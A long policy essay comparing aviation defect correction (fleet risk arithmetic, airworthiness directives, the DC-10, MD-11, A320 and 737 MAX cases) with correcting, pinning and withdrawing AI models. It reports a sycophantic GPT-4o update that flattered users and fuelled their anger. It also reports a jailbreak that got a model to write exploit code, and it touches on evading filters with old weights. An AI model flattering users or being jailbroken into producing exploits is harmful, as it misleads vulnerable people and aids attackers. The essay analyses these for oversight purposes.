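An average can also hide a small group at much greater risk. If all the harm came from the one session in 10,000 that concerned drug doses, each of those sessions would carry a risk of one in 100,000. Both regulators' methods would require a separate calculation for them. Averaging the harm over a billion sessions, most of which have nothing to do with medicine, would be like including aircraft that never had the bad bolts.

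EASA's lifetime allowance for each aircraft is harder to adapt to AI models. Developers make and delete copies of a model as demand changes, so a copy has no natural equivalent of 60,000 flight hours. An allowance for each user might make more sense, but somebody would have to decide how many sessions count as a lifetime of use.

### What is missing

The largest gap is the lack of a measured *r*. A developer could begin with a chain of probabilities like the FAA's. For instance, one session in 100,000 might contain a dangerous answer, one such answer in 1,000 might reach somebody able and willing to act on it, and one such person in ten might cause severe harm. Multiplying these gives one in a billion. The developer can estimate the first number by sampling sessions, if its privacy terms allow. The other two depend on what people do afterwards, which the developer seldom sees. If both were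 wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the true time limit could be anywhere from a minute and a half to ten days.

Heavy use doesn't solve this, because an estimate based on sessions without severe harm is worthless unless somebody would have noticed such harm and traced it to the model. Under the FAA's rule for failures that have never happened, 693 million such sessions would support an estimate of one in a billion per session, and the model in the illustration would complete that many in about 17 hours.

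Testing before release also has limits. The National Academies describe work for the US nuclear regulator that starts with an estimate based on how a program was developed, then updates it with test results. Such methods need a great many tests, and the test conditions may not represent real use, especially for a chatbot, whose users can type anything. Misuse is even harder to estimate, because the failure rate can rise a thousandfold in an afternoon once someone publishes a prompt that gets past a filter, and neither a constant rate nor a Weibull curve describes such a jump.

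A design error may be present in every aircraft from the start, so it makes no sense to ask how often it occurs. In its handbook, the FAA tells engineers to use the frequency of another event in the sequence leading to an accident. Every copy of an AI model likewise has the same flaw at the same time, so the useful frequency is how often people supply the input that triggers it.

Shared flaws also violate the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose each of two safety filters misses one dangerous request in 1,000. If their failures were independent, only one in a million would get past both. But if the filters were trained on similar data, a request that got past the first might have a 50% chance of getting past the second. One in 2,000 would then get past both, 500 times as many. The National Academies criticised TARAM for treating shared causes of failure only qualitatively, and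 warned that ignoring known dependence can make an unsafe aircraft look safe.

Dependence between copies creates a different problem. The fleet limit does not distinguish between a 10% chance of one severe incident and a one-in-1,000 chance of 100 simultaneous incidents, because both have an expected total of 0.1 incidents. Most people would want to treat these differently, particularly if the 100 incidents were coordinated attacks on hospitals.

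The FAA's capacitor example also depends on a fixed design, as the 8.64 million flight hours are useful evidence because the entertainment unit was the same throughout. A developer that changes its model, filters and system prompt every few weeks cannot simply add up the sessions from before and after a change. It could treat each version as a *sub-fleet*, the FAA's term for a group of aircraft that needs its own calculation, and add the results. It would need a good change log and would have less evidence for each version. Nobody could do this for publicly released weights that strangers had fine-tuned.

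Finally, the calculation needs a target, which is the acceptable number of catastrophes per year. California's SB 53 defines how large a catastrophe must be but doesn't set this number. Aviation's figure came from decades of accidents and flight hours, and regulators could ask airlines to match or improve on that record. A new technology has no such record. A government would have to choose the number, because a developer that chose its own could give itself ten times as long to correct a defect by tolerating ten times the harm.

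Developers could still use the arithmetic to decide which defect to correct first. The FAA does this by converting the risk a fleet would add over the next 90 days into a score that rises by two points for each tenfold increase in risk. Suppose one fault in a model has a one-in-10-billion chance of causing severe harm in each of a billion daily sessions. A second fault is 100 times as likely to cause severe harm in a session, but only a million sessions a day use the feature that contains it. The first adds 0.1 expected cases a day and the second 0.01, so the developer should start with the first. An error that made both estimates ten times too high would not change the order.

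## Service bulletins and airworthiness directives

Once engineers have calculated how soon a defect needs correcting, the type certificate holder advises airlines what to do, and a regulator can require them to do it. The holder sends its customers a *service bulletin*, which recommends an inspection or change and explains how to carry it out, or a less formal *service letter*. An airline may decline to act on either. If a regulator wants the work done on every affected aircraft, it issues an *airworthiness directive*, which airlines must obey.

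### From proposal to order

Under point 21.A.3B of the EU's design rules, EASA must issue a directive when it finds an unsafe condition that results from a deficiency in an aircraft, or in something installed on it, and is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft. So a faulty procedure that every workshop might follow may well need a directive, while damage that one workshop did to one aircraft may not.

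The holder must then propose a correction, an inspection or both, and submit the details to EASA for approval. Once they are approved, the holder must make the instructions available to every operator and owner it knows of, and to anyone else who has to comply and asks for them. EASA's order gives the instructions legal force. In the United States, 14 CFR 39.7 makes it a violation to operate an aircraft that does not meet an applicable directive, and 39.9 counts each flight as a separate violation, so an airline that flew one uncorrected aircraft six times a day for a week would commit 42 violations.

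A directive must contain at least five things. The examples in the table come from EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced a November 2025 emergency order on the flight-control computers of the Airbus A320 family.

| What a directive must contain | The A320 example |
|---|---|
| The unsafe condition | A computer fault could move the elevators, the panels on the tail that pitch the nose up or down, without a command. At worst this could overload the aircraft's structure |
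| The aircraft affected | Listed models of the A319, A320 and A321, with all serial numbers |
| The action required | Replace or modify each computer of version L104, returning to the older L103+ |
| The time allowed | Before the next flight, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop |
| The date of entry into force | 29 November 2025 for the emergency order, and 22 July 2026 for its replacement |

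The holder drafts the remedy because it has the drawings, loads and test results needed to check that a repair won't weaken something nearby. It has no legal authority over its customers, and its conflicts of interest are a good reason not to give it any. It sells spare parts and new aircraft, so it may profit from an unnecessary modification, but it may also lose money and reputation by admitting that a modification is necessary. A regulator can consider people the holder does not represent, such as passengers who would be stranded by a grounding. It normally has to publish its proposal and consider objections, though in an emergency it can act first and invite comments later.

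A directive makes only some of the manufacturer's instructions legally binding. Under the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the American version of the A320 order, airlines must follow the steps labelled "required for compliance" exactly, but may replace the others with accepted methods of their own. An airline that wants to change a required step can ask the FAA to approve an *alternative method of compliance*, which must provide an acceptable level of safety.

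### The DC-10's cargo door

On 12 June 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 burst open over Windsor, Ontario. The hold lost pressure at once, and the air in the cabin above pushed part of the floor down onto the control cables beneath it. The crew managed to land in Detroit, and nobody died. The door had looked locked because a baggage handler had forced its handle shut, although the latches had not fully closed.

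The NTSB recommended that the FAA require a lock that nobody could close unless the door was secure, and vents to equalise the pressure between the cabin and the hold. But the FAA did not order vents, and its head, John Shaffer, agreed with Jackson McGowan, who ran McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division, that the company would deal with the door through service bulletins. One bulletin called for a support plate to stop handlers forcing the handle, and another for a small window through which they could check a locking pin.

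On 3 March 1974 the same door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 soon after it left Paris. The floor collapsed, the crew lost control and all 346 people on board died. McDonnell Douglas's factory records listed the support plate as fitted before delivery, but it was missing. The FAA then made changes to the door compulsory and later required stronger floors or better venting on large airliners.

A directive in 1972 would have sped up the work on other DC-10s. It might not have saved this one, because the airline's paperwork recorded the modification as complete. The omission of the vents is a better reason to criticise the private agreement. The vents would probably have protected the floor even when the door was insecure, and the FAA would have found it harder to leave them out if it had needed to answer objections in public.

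### UPS Flight 2976

The MD-11 is a later development of the DC-10. On 4 November 2025 a UPS cargo MD-11 lost its left engine and pylon while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed into nearby buildings. Three crew members and 12 people on the ground died.

The rear of each pylon hangs from the wing by a bearing held in two lugs. The bearing is a metal ball inside a ring called a *race*. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, fatigue cracks had started all the way round the race, at the edge of a groove on its inner surface, and the race had broken in two. Fatigue accounted for about 75% of the broken surface. NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps in Aircraft Safety* (2026) explains that, with the race split, the lugs carried the load unevenly until they fractured too.

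Boeing, which took over McDonnell Douglas in 1997, received its first report of a broken race 23 years before the crash. One of the lugs on the aircraft in that report had already bent. Aviation Week reports that investigators found no evidence that Boeing had put the case through its safety review process, which would have brought it to the FAA's attention.

Boeing sent operators a service letter about the bearing in 2008 and revised it in 2011. The revised letter described four failures on three aircraft and concluded that a failure would not endanger a flight. It recommended installing a redesigned bearing without the groove when an old one was no longer fit for use, but airlines could still install the old design. McDonnell Douglas had apparently considered such failures more serious. Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a 1980 bulletin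 had called failures of this race a "safety of flight condition".

The NTSB's lead investigator testified that UPS read the letters and decided that it did not need to do anything more (Claims Journal, 2026). A UPS executive testified that Boeing's letters had made the problem sound "almost benign". In the 2011 letter, Boeing had called the existing inspection requirements sufficient and also said that changes for the bearing were warranted. A mechanic at the company that maintained the aircraft had never heard of that letter. Boeing had also written a better inspection of the bearing into the maintenance manual. But according to UPS's account in Funk (2026), Boeing never added it to the approved schedule that would have required mechanics to do it.

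In 2015 Boeing asked the FAA to let airlines inspect the engine mounts every 29,260 flights instead of every 19,900, and the FAA agreed. AVweb's *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976* lists five earlier failures of the bearing race, which occurred after 6,058 to 13,650 flights. The aircraft that crashed had made 21,043. Under the old limit, mechanics would have had to inspect its mounts thoroughly about 1,100 flights before the crash. Teresa Konopka, the safety engineer who wrote the article, blames the bearing's original classification as secondary structure, meaning that its failure would not be catastrophic. Parts classified this way received less scrutiny, and Boeing kept the classification after the merger.

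Operators had found at least ten such failures before the crash, but the FAA had heard of only four. FAA officials testified that four cases spread over years would not have revealed a trend. They had also believed that if one lug broke, the other would carry the load and the damage would be easy to see. A directive in 2011 would have taken the decision away from UPS, but the FAA would first have had to find an unsafe condition and, like Boeing, it had misjudged what a broken race could do.

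The FAA grounded the MD-11 on 8 November, within four days of the crash, and six days later it added the DC-10 and MD-10, whose engine mounts are similar. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) puts the number of American aircraft affected at 167. No aircraft could fly until its operator had inspected and corrected it by a method that the FAA approved. The remedy usually comes before the order, but this time Boeing still had to work out the method when the FAA issued the order.

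This took until May 2026. FedEx resumed flights on 10 May, and airlines must now replace the bearings every 4,000 flights, about two-thirds of the lowest figure in AVweb's list. UPS retired all its MD-11s. Funk reported in July that the NTSB might not publish its final report until late 2026 or early 2027. Guzzetti expects Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance company to share the blame.

### The A320's elevator computer

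The A320 correction was much quicker. An A320 had pitched down without a command from its pilots and briefly lost some height. Airbus identified a malfunction in the computer that controls the elevators and ailerons as a possible contributing factor. On 28 November 2025, Airbus sent airlines instructions for replacing or modifying the computer. EASA and the FAA made the work compulsory the same day.

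The order affected around 6,000 aircraft worldwide, according to ch-aviation. Newer aircraft needed only a software change, which reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most. Older aircraft needed new hardware. Airbus said on 1 December that fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for the fix. The FAA's directive covered 2,007 aircraft on the US register, but only about 550 had the configuration that might need correcting. The FAA estimated three hours' labour for each, or $255, but had no figure for parts.

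The FAA also had a list of the American owners and operators it knew of. It sent them all its emergency order, which bound each of them on receipt. Formal publication in January extended the order to anyone the FAA had missed.

Airbus could move quickly because it had an older software version to go back to and knew which configurations had the new one. Boeing had to understand how the MD-11's engine mount had failed before it could propose anything. Airbus followed the return to the old A320 software with full service bulletins in December, and EASA consulted on a revised directive in April 2026. The directive it adopted in July lets airlines install later computers that Airbus has approved, so they no longer have to stay with L103+.

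### Withdrawing an update to a model

AI developers also restore older versions when an update goes wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people who relied on it emotionally or had mental health problems.

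According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old model back first and paying users later on 29 April, according to The Decoder (2025).

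The prompt change was a temporary measure, like a new procedure an airline might give its crews while it waits for a part. Unlike Airbus, OpenAI did not need a regulator's order or its customers' help for either step. It also had nobody outside the company to confirm that the old version was an adequate fix.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement.

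Anthropic's problems with Claude Code in 2026 suggest that a fault can take much longer to notice than to undo. The company removed a limit on the length of answers after four days, but took 34 days to reverse a lower default level of reasoning that it had deliberately chosen.

Neither company had to update copies on other people's machines. By contrast, when Moonshot AI corrected the chat template for Kimi K2, a host that had downloaded the old one kept using it until someone replaced the file. UPS was in a similar position with the maintenance manual, because a better procedure existed but no one was required to use it.

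### Pinned versions and forced migration

Developers that sell access to their models often give each release a dated name. A deployer can request a particular release and keep using it, which is called *version pinning*, or use a general name that points to the newest release. Pinning would have kept an update like the sycophantic one out of a product, but it would also keep out a correction to a dangerous fault in the pinned version.

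Deployers have a sound reason to pin a model version. Retraining a model to correct one behaviour can change others, because the same weights produce all of them. OpenAI tested the changes in its GPT-4o update individually and each looked beneficial, but together they weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. One change rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer to be told they are right.

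A deployer cannot easily rule out such side effects. Suppose a correction introduces a new fault that appears in one answer in 1,000. If the deployer tries 500 test questions, the chance of seeing the fault even once is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

With 3,000 questions, the chance of the fault appearing would be about 95%, but somebody would have to read the answers closely enough to recognise it. A hospital that has spent months checking a model's summaries of patients' notes may reasonably hesitate to replace the model overnight, but a time limit like EASA's for a large fleet might allow only hours.

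The developer could reduce this conflict by making the correction as narrow as possible. A filter that blocks one kind of request doesn't change the model's weights, so it is less likely to affect the hospital's summaries. The developer could also correct each pinned version separately, as software companies do with security patches for old releases. With six versions in use, it would have to develop and test six corrections, which is a good reason to limit how many versions it supports.

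If the developer runs the model, it can switch off the old version. Deployers must then move to a newer one or stop, a situation called *forced migration*. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days, after many users complained.

A developer may retire a version because it is dangerous or because it is expensive to keep running, and a deployer may find it hard to tell which. Any notice of forced migration should at least include the five contents of an airworthiness directive. A developer that had to name the unsafe condition, the affected versions and the deadline would find it harder to present a cost saving as a safety measure. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance, because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that its release notes had included too little information about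 the changes.

Aviation's alternative methods of compliance would also be useful here. If the fault concerned drug doses and the hospital used the model only to summarise notes, the hospital could ask to keep the old version with questions about doses blocked. Someone other than the hospital would have to judge whether the block was good enough. At present that would be the developer, which might prefer to stop paying for the old version.

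### Could a regulator order deployers to install a correction?

No regulator has a general legal power over AI models like the one EASA and the FAA have over aircraft. The EU's AI Act comes closest. Under Article 79, national authorities can order the "relevant operator" of a risky AI system that breaks the rules to correct, withdraw or recall it. The Act's definition of an operator includes deployers. Article 82 lets authorities act against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, just as an aircraft can meet every certification rule and still be unsafe.

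These powers are designed for one system at a time. An authority must evaluate the system before giving the order, and the Act has no procedure for approving a developer's correction and making it compulsory for everyone who uses the model. For general-purpose models, Article 93 lets the Commission request that the provider reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Those requests go to the provider, so a bank with its own copy of the weights would not have to act on them.

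The provider of a high-risk system could also make safety corrections binding indirectly, if its instructions set a deadline for installing them. The Act requires the instructions to cover maintenance, including software updates, and Article 26 will require deployers to follow them. This would make something like a service bulletin binding without a regulator's approval, which aviation avoids for the reasons already given. It would also depend on the provider of the finished system passing on corrections from the developer of the model inside it.

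California's and New York's laws on frontier developers mainly require them to publish safety plans and report incidents. US federal law goes further for some products. If an AI system counts as a medical device and is likely to cause serious harm, the Food and Drug Administration can order its maker to stop distributing it and to tell hospitals to stop using it.

Car recalls are closer to how most product law works. The US government can order a manufacturer to offer a free repair, but federal law does not require ordinary owners to accept it. Since 2016, however, larger rental companies have had to repair a recalled car before renting it out again. The same distinction would suit AI. A regulator could require hosts to install an approved correction before serving any more customers, while a person who runs a model on a laptop would only receive a warning.

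The regulator would need a register of hosts and the versions they run, and it could not rely only on the hosts' own reports. The Turkish DC-10 was missing a support plate that its records showed as fitted. A test like Gao and colleagues' could compare a host's answers with those of the corrected model, though it might not detect a small correction. The regulator could also send the host the requests that used to trigger the fault.

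When a model's weights are published, an order to correct a fault could reach companies that a government can identify, including hospitals and banks. But someone who wanted the fault, for instance because it let them get past a safety filter, would keep the old file.

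## When the regulator depends on the designer's judgement

EASA and the FAA can order airlines to correct a defect, but they get most of their information about it from the type certificate holder, which also employs far more engineers who know the type. A regulator would need its own design office for every manufacturer to repeat all of those engineers' work, so both the United States and the EU leave much of the checking to the designer's staff.

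### Who checks the designer's work

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the government. Under Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA's main scheme for companies, some of a manufacturer's employees decide on the FAA's behalf whether part of a design complies with the rules, while remaining on the company's payroll. In 2019 Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, and the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 people.

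In the EU, a design organisation declares that its own design complies. EASA chooses which parts of the evidence to examine and issues the type certificate. To gain EASA's approval, the organisation must first show that it has a satisfactory *design management system* (point 21.A.239 of EASA's rules). The system must include an *independent verification function*, which checks the evidence of compliance before the organisation relies on it. If one engineer calculates that a bracket can carry a certain load, another has to verify the calculation. A separate *independent monitoring function* checks that the organisation is following its system and that the system is adequate. It reports to the manager accountable for the whole organisation. EASA can also allow an approved organisation to approve minor changes and repairs itself.

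An engineer who checks a colleague's work has the same employer as that colleague. The second engineer is likely to catch an arithmetic error, but may be slower to question an assumption that the company's sales depend on. Boeing made such an assumption about how pilots would react to a fault in the 737 MAX.

### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

The MAX was an older airliner with larger engines, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the measured *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, so a single false reading could trigger it. It could move the stabiliser for up to ten seconds. Pilots could reverse the movement with a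 switch, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released it.

Boeing wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing had agreed in 2011 to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots could not fly both versions interchangeably. Boeing assumed that a crew would need only four seconds to respond correctly if MCAS activated by mistake. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic", but Boeing didn't tell the FAA about that test.

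Boeing later changed the design so that MCAS could lower the nose much further. The US transport department's inspector general found that Boeing failed to submit certification documents on the changes, as AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports. FAA flight-test staff knew of the changes, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they did not.

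On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A refurbished sensor had been reading 21 degrees too high. The American workshop that supplied it and the mechanics who installed it in Indonesia had both missed the error. MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counteract it.

A cockpit alert should have shown that the aircraft's two sensors disagreed. The alert was part of the approved type design, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display, which fewer than 20% of MAX aircraft had. Boeing had known this since August 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020. In the meantime it kept delivering aircraft that did not conform to their approved design.

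Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November telling crews to treat the fault as a runaway stabiliser, for which they already had a procedure. It described the movements that MCAS could cause but did not name the system. The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive the next day with almost the same list of symptoms, and gave Boeing's analysis as its reason for acting.

A draft of the directive named MCAS, but the FAA removed the name because it did not appear in pilots' manuals and the agency thought it might confuse them in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House committee that the directive did not give pilots an adequate understanding of the system. The warnings in an MCAS failure also differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, which would slow pilots' diagnosis. Most MAX crews had never heard of MCAS when Boeing explained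 it to airlines on 10 November, after many airlines had asked for information.

In December 2018 the FAA's engineers made their own estimate using TARAM, the agency's method for calculating fleet risk. They estimated that without a correction the fault would cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's life, assuming that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

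A rough calculation suggests why that seemed tolerable. The FAA expected the fleet to reach about 4,800 aircraft and to fly for 30 to 45 years. If all 4,800 flew throughout, 15 accidents would mean one every 9,600 to 14,400 aircraft-years. An average of about 300 MAX aircraft were flying between late October and early March, or roughly 110 aircraft-years in total. At that rate, the chance of another such crash in that period would have been about 1%. The fleet would take years to reach 4,800, so this somewhat understates the risk, but not by enough to make a second crash likely.

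In January 2019 the FAA began its first detailed review of MCAS. A draft dated 8 February found that Boeing had complied with the rules. Six days later Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told congressional leaders that the Lion Air crash was a "one off" and attributed it to poor pilot performance. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft on 10 March, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off and killed all 157 people on board. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) puts the death toll from the two crashes at 346.

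A second crash within five months was strong, though not conclusive, evidence that the 1% estimate was too low. The most likely error was the assumption about pilots, since Boeing had withheld the results of the test that most clearly contradicted it. The FAA could have questioned that assumption even without those results. It knew that the Lion Air crew had failed to recover, and it had warned in its own directive that other crews might have difficulty controlling the aircraft.

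It is unclear how much a larger staff would have helped. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), the House committee also found that FAA managers overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". A regulator needs engineers who can dispute the designer's analysis and managers who will support them.

### Other countries act first

China grounded its MAX aircraft on 11 March, the day after the second crash, and Indonesia did so later that day. Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and the EU followed on 12 March. The FAA said that evening that its review had found no systemic performance problem and no basis for a grounding. Canada grounded the aircraft on the morning of 13 March, and the United States did so a few hours later.

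By then investigators had found evidence in the wreckage of how the Ethiopian aircraft was configured after take-off, and better satellite tracking had shown that its flight path was similar to Lion Air's. The FAA cited both findings in its emergency order.

China acted because two new aircraft of the same type had crashed in similar circumstances within five months. It had not done a better engineering analysis, but as the State of Registry it was free to act. Countries can also close their airspace to foreign aircraft, as the United Kingdom and the EU did.

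The FAA had some reason to be cautious. A country may ground a foreign-built aircraft for political reasons, and China was then in a trade dispute with the United States. If regulators grounded aircraft after every crash before investigators knew anything, airlines would often have to cancel flights for no benefit. But a regulator can quickly lift a mistaken grounding, and the countries that acted on 11 and 12 March turned out to be right.

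Foreign regulators also took part in deciding when the MAX could return. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists a technical review with experts from nine other aviation authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and the EU. The reviewers concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's certification work on it. Brazil, Canada and the EU joined the FAA in testing the new pilot training. The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020 and issued a directive requiring the corrections. Canada and the EU made their own decisions in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

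The extra reviews were useful because the FAA's relationship with Boeing was still a problem. The Senate Commerce Committee found that during recertification, after both crashes, Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

### What Congress changed in 2020

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA now approves the people a large manufacturer appoints to act on the FAA's behalf, and assigns advisers to them. Managers who interfere with these appointees' work face penalties. The FAA may not delegate its findings on a new and critical design feature until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

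Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot, which would include MCAS. The Act strengthened whistleblower protections and required large manufacturers to adopt safety management systems.

Since then the FAA has been quicker to act against Boeing. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day and later limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month. The MAX 7 and MAX 10, which Boeing had expected to deliver by about 2020, were still awaiting certification at the end of 2025.

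The evidence on independence is less encouraging. In February 2021 the inspector general found that Boeing's delegated unit was not independent enough and made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted, according to AIN. In February 2024 an expert panel required by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit but that the unit's members could still face retaliation. In October 2024 the inspector general also judged the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production ineffective. The Alaska aircraft lost a fuselage panel because workers had not refitted the panel's bolts, so that accident is evidence about factory supervision more than about the new design rules.

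After the MAX crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing sign the airworthiness certificates of new MAX aircraft and inspected each one itself. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing sign the certificates again in alternate weeks. The FAA can now compare the aircraft its own inspectors pass with those Boeing's employees pass, which is a sensible way to check whether delegation is working.

### The order to withdraw two Anthropic models

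In June 2026 the US government overrode the judgement of the AI developer Anthropic, which had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it for defensive work.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners living in the United States without permanent residency, and the company's own foreign staff. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

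The Commerce Department cited two provisions of export law, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The department notifies the company through an *is-informed letter*, which takes effect without public consultation.

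The department cited this risk of diversion as its reason but gave no details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government was worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had prompted Fable 5 to find flaws in software. In one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

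The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents the government's account as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that all eight other models it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

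If a defect in one airliner also existed in eight others, a regulator would want to correct all nine. Jailbreaks are different because attackers can choose their model. Withdrawing Fable 5 would do little to stop someone who could get the same code from Haiku, so Anthropic's comparison is relevant to whether the order reduced any risk. The comparison does not show whether the same technique could have been extended to something more dangerous.

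The Commerce Department relaxed the order on 26 June by letting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the diversion risk, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access returned the next day.

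### Objections to the order

Lawyers questioned whether answering a prompt is an export. Under the department's rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But a user of Fable 5 receives only answers, not the weights or source code. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of software as outside the export rules. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend the rules to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already covered it.

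The government could argue that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this argument. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible, and stronger for the weights than for access to a running model. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

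Other critics, including the R Street Institute, a think tank, objected to the procedure. R Street complained that the government had published no criteria and had singled out a company it disliked. The Defense Department was already in court over its decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. People therefore had reason to suspect hostility towards the designer, which can distort a technical judgement as badly as the closeness between regulator and designer that people suspected with the 737 MAX.

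Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that issues these letters, defended the process before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and did not need the review by other departments that a licence application gets. He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools" to limit a model if they did not follow the president's executive order of 2 June.

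That order set up a voluntary system under which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to release the model widely. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the result licensing in all but name. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but argues that Congress should require disclosure and court review. The government finished its framework in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare in October, points out that this left it unclear which models the framework covered and whether developers could still share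 them with foreign governments.

By July the administration was considering an independent regulator, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

### What government testers can examine

Kessler told the committee that assessing models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, can test a model before release only if the developer agrees.

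They and several private organisations tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Together with Anthropic's staff, they spent thousands of hours on the tests, and none of them found a *universal jailbreak*, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had approved the release. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department restricted the model because of a report from Amazon. By Anthropic's account, CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

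A government is right to act on an outsider's report if its own tests missed something. But the Commerce Department never publicly explained why Amazon's finding outweighed the earlier tests, so nobody outside could tell whether the department had disputed Anthropic's analysis or ignored it.

Developers can give testers more access than ordinary customers get. In 2025 Anthropic let both institutes examine early versions of its safeguards and use models with some protections removed. This helps them tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or refuses to use it. Testers can also repeat a test thousands of times without endangering anyone, while testing a pilot's reactions takes a simulator and a crew. In this respect a government could check a developer's claims more cheaply than the FAA could check Boeing's.

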